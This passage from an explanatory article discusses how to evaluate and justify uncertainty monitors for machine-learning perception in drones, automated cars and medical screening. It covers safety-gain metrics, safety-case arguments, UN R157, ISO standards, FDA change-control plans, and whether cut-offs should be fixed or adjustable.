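Hodge and colleagues consider it a mistake to treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, as some papers do. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still fail in the case that causes an accident. Unfamiliar inputs, such as the pink house, are also not necessarily dangerous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, which shares four authors with the Ferreira survey, therefore argues that researchers should test whether monitors catch a model's actual errors, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

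Even that can mislead, because many errors do no harm. Ferreira and colleagues describe three measures that apply to the whole system. Safety gain is the harm that the monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the useful work that the monitor stops. In the simplest version, each is a share of all inputs. On the drone's 1,000 test images, the cut-off blocked 20 wrong answers (a safety gain of 2.0%), let 47 wrong answers through (a residual hazard of 4.7%) and blocked 40 right answers (an availability cost of 4.0%).

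These figures assume that every wrong answer is dangerous and every landing is safe. Suppose instead that only 10 of the 67 wrong answers would have caused a collision, and the cut-off blocked two of those 10. If five of the other 58 landings injured someone, the cut-off prevented two accidents and caused five, so the safety gain is −0.3%.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) use a version of the measures that cannot detect this, because it counts every intervention as safe. They trained a monitor to predict when an object detector would miss something, based on the weather, the type of street, the time of day and the image quality. The monitor uses human-readable fuzzy rules, which allow an image to partly match a set of conditions. The table compares it with other monitors on dangerous misses, meaning failures to detect a stopped car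 ahead. All figures are percentages of images.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.22 | 0.35 | 39.1 |
| Decision tree | 0.11 | 0.38 | 39.6 |
| Neural network | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.00 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the others, but it prevented none of the dangerous misses. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have had the same safety gain without reducing availability. The neural network prevented most of the dangerous misses, but it also intervened needlessly on 77% of images. Judging by the rates, there were only about 13 dangerous misses in total, so the differences in safety gain are uncertain. Salvi and colleagues say the fuzzy monitor's gain was low because the conditions in which the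 detector was unreliable had already been excluded, which left less for a monitor to prevent.

Hodge and colleagues also find that the field lacks standard measures and, outside image analysis, standard test data. Few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the longest time it could take, which a safety case needs.

### An argument for the drone's cut-off

The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues break a safety case into claims, the evidence for each claim, and the reasoning that connects them. Engineers also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, and try to answer each one. For a monitored sensor, they must justify the sensor, the monitor and the recovery action, and then show that the three work together. An argument of this kind for the delivery drone might have five steps:

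| Step | Claim | Evidence | How a crane could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Limiting accepted errors keeps the risk of collision acceptable | Hazard analysis, accident reports | Nobody thought of cranes |
| Score | Wrong answers usually get high doubt scores | Tests on labelled images | The crane scores 0.03 |
| Calibration data | The held-out images represent real flights | Records of places, times and weather | None of the images shows a crane |
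| Error bound | The cut-off keeps accepted errors below the limit | Conformal calculation | The crane is not exchangeable with the held-out images |
| Reaction | The drone can land safely after an alarm | Simulations and flight tests | There is no alarm |

A more sophisticated score doesn't necessarily fix the second step. Conformal prediction can return a single answer, with a confidence that depends on how badly the next-best answer fits the earlier examples. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this confidence is very high for an input that fits no class. If the crane fits "open air" badly and "building" even worse, the confidence in "open air" can be 99%. A second number, called credibility, would then be very low, so they suggest setting a minimum for both. But if the measure of fit comes from the classifier's own probabilities, a crane with a 97% probability of "open air" counts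 as a good fit, and its credibility is high too.

Adding sensors helps only if they fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority will detect 99.1% of objects. But if the training data for all five lacked cranes, all five may miss a crane.

Salvi and colleagues quantify a similar argument for a car approaching a stopped car. They put the detector's miss rate within the permitted conditions at 23%, and assume that the car travels at 40 km/h, takes ten images a second and meets a stopped car every 500 metres. Counting every miss as a crash would give about 5 crashes per 10,000 images, or 18 an hour, which is far too pessimistic because a crash in their scenario takes 14 misses in a row. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in 800 million. But a detector that fails to recognise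 an unusual vehicle in one image will probably fail in the next 13 as well, so one in 800 million is far too optimistic for unfamiliar inputs.

### What rules and standards require

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in their lane on motorways, sets limits on speed, timing and braking but no cut-off for uncertainty. It allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h when it took effect in 2021, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. If the system can't continue, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, and slows to a stop, generally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

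The ten seconds matter for the choice of cut-off. At 60 km/h, the car travels 167 metres before it starts to slow down and another 35 metres before it stops. At 130 km/h, the distances are 361 and 163 metres. If doubt about the camera's output prompted the request, the car may have to rely on that output until it stops. The regulation also requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent, but the car has to detect the danger first.

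The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm from systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as a camera model that doesn't recognise an overturned lorry. It requires engineers to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios they know about and search for ones they don't, and the manufacturer must justify the remaining risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers machine learning in road vehicles, including assurance arguments and monitoring after release. Neither document prescribes a value for an uncertainty cut-off, and both are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

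Another standard, ISO 34503, covers how to describe the conditions in which an automated car may drive. Salvi and colleagues used it to exclude, for example, city streets on clear nights when image quality is poor. The format they chose requires another monitor to detect when the car leaves the permitted conditions. They assumed this monitor existed, so their results don't show how the system would handle unfamiliar conditions.

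The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise some changes to medical AI in advance. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe each change, how the manufacturer will make and test it, and its benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows its authorised plan can then make the changes without a new application. A plan can include changes that differ between hospitals, so it could presumably include resetting a breast-screening cut-off after an upgrade to the X-ray machine. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

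### Freezing the number or letting it change

The argument for freezing a cut-off is that the evidence in a safety case applies to a specific model and cut-off. Changing the cut-off changes the rates of missed alarms and false alarms, so the old tests no longer show that the system meets its requirements. Hodge and colleagues see a similar problem with detectors that keep learning after release, because the detectors' behaviour can drift further from what the designers intended.

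A fixed cut-off doesn't guarantee constant behaviour, as the Scottish screening service found when a software upgrade to its X-ray machines multiplied the recall rate. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that leaving a system unchanged can be riskier than updating it. Before making a change, they ask engineers to compare the two risks, assess how the change would affect other components and plan new tests.

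Regulators could approve a procedure for changing the cut-off, rather than a single value. The procedure would state what data justify a change, how far the cut-off may move, what tests must come first and how to reverse the change. This works best where somebody has time to check the results and they arrive quickly, which they do not in breast screening.

If software may tighten its own cut-off but needs a person's approval to loosen it, a safety case would still need evidence for changes in both directions. Tightening causes more stops, and stops can do harm, as they did when Waymo cars blocked emergency vehicles during the San Francisco blackout.
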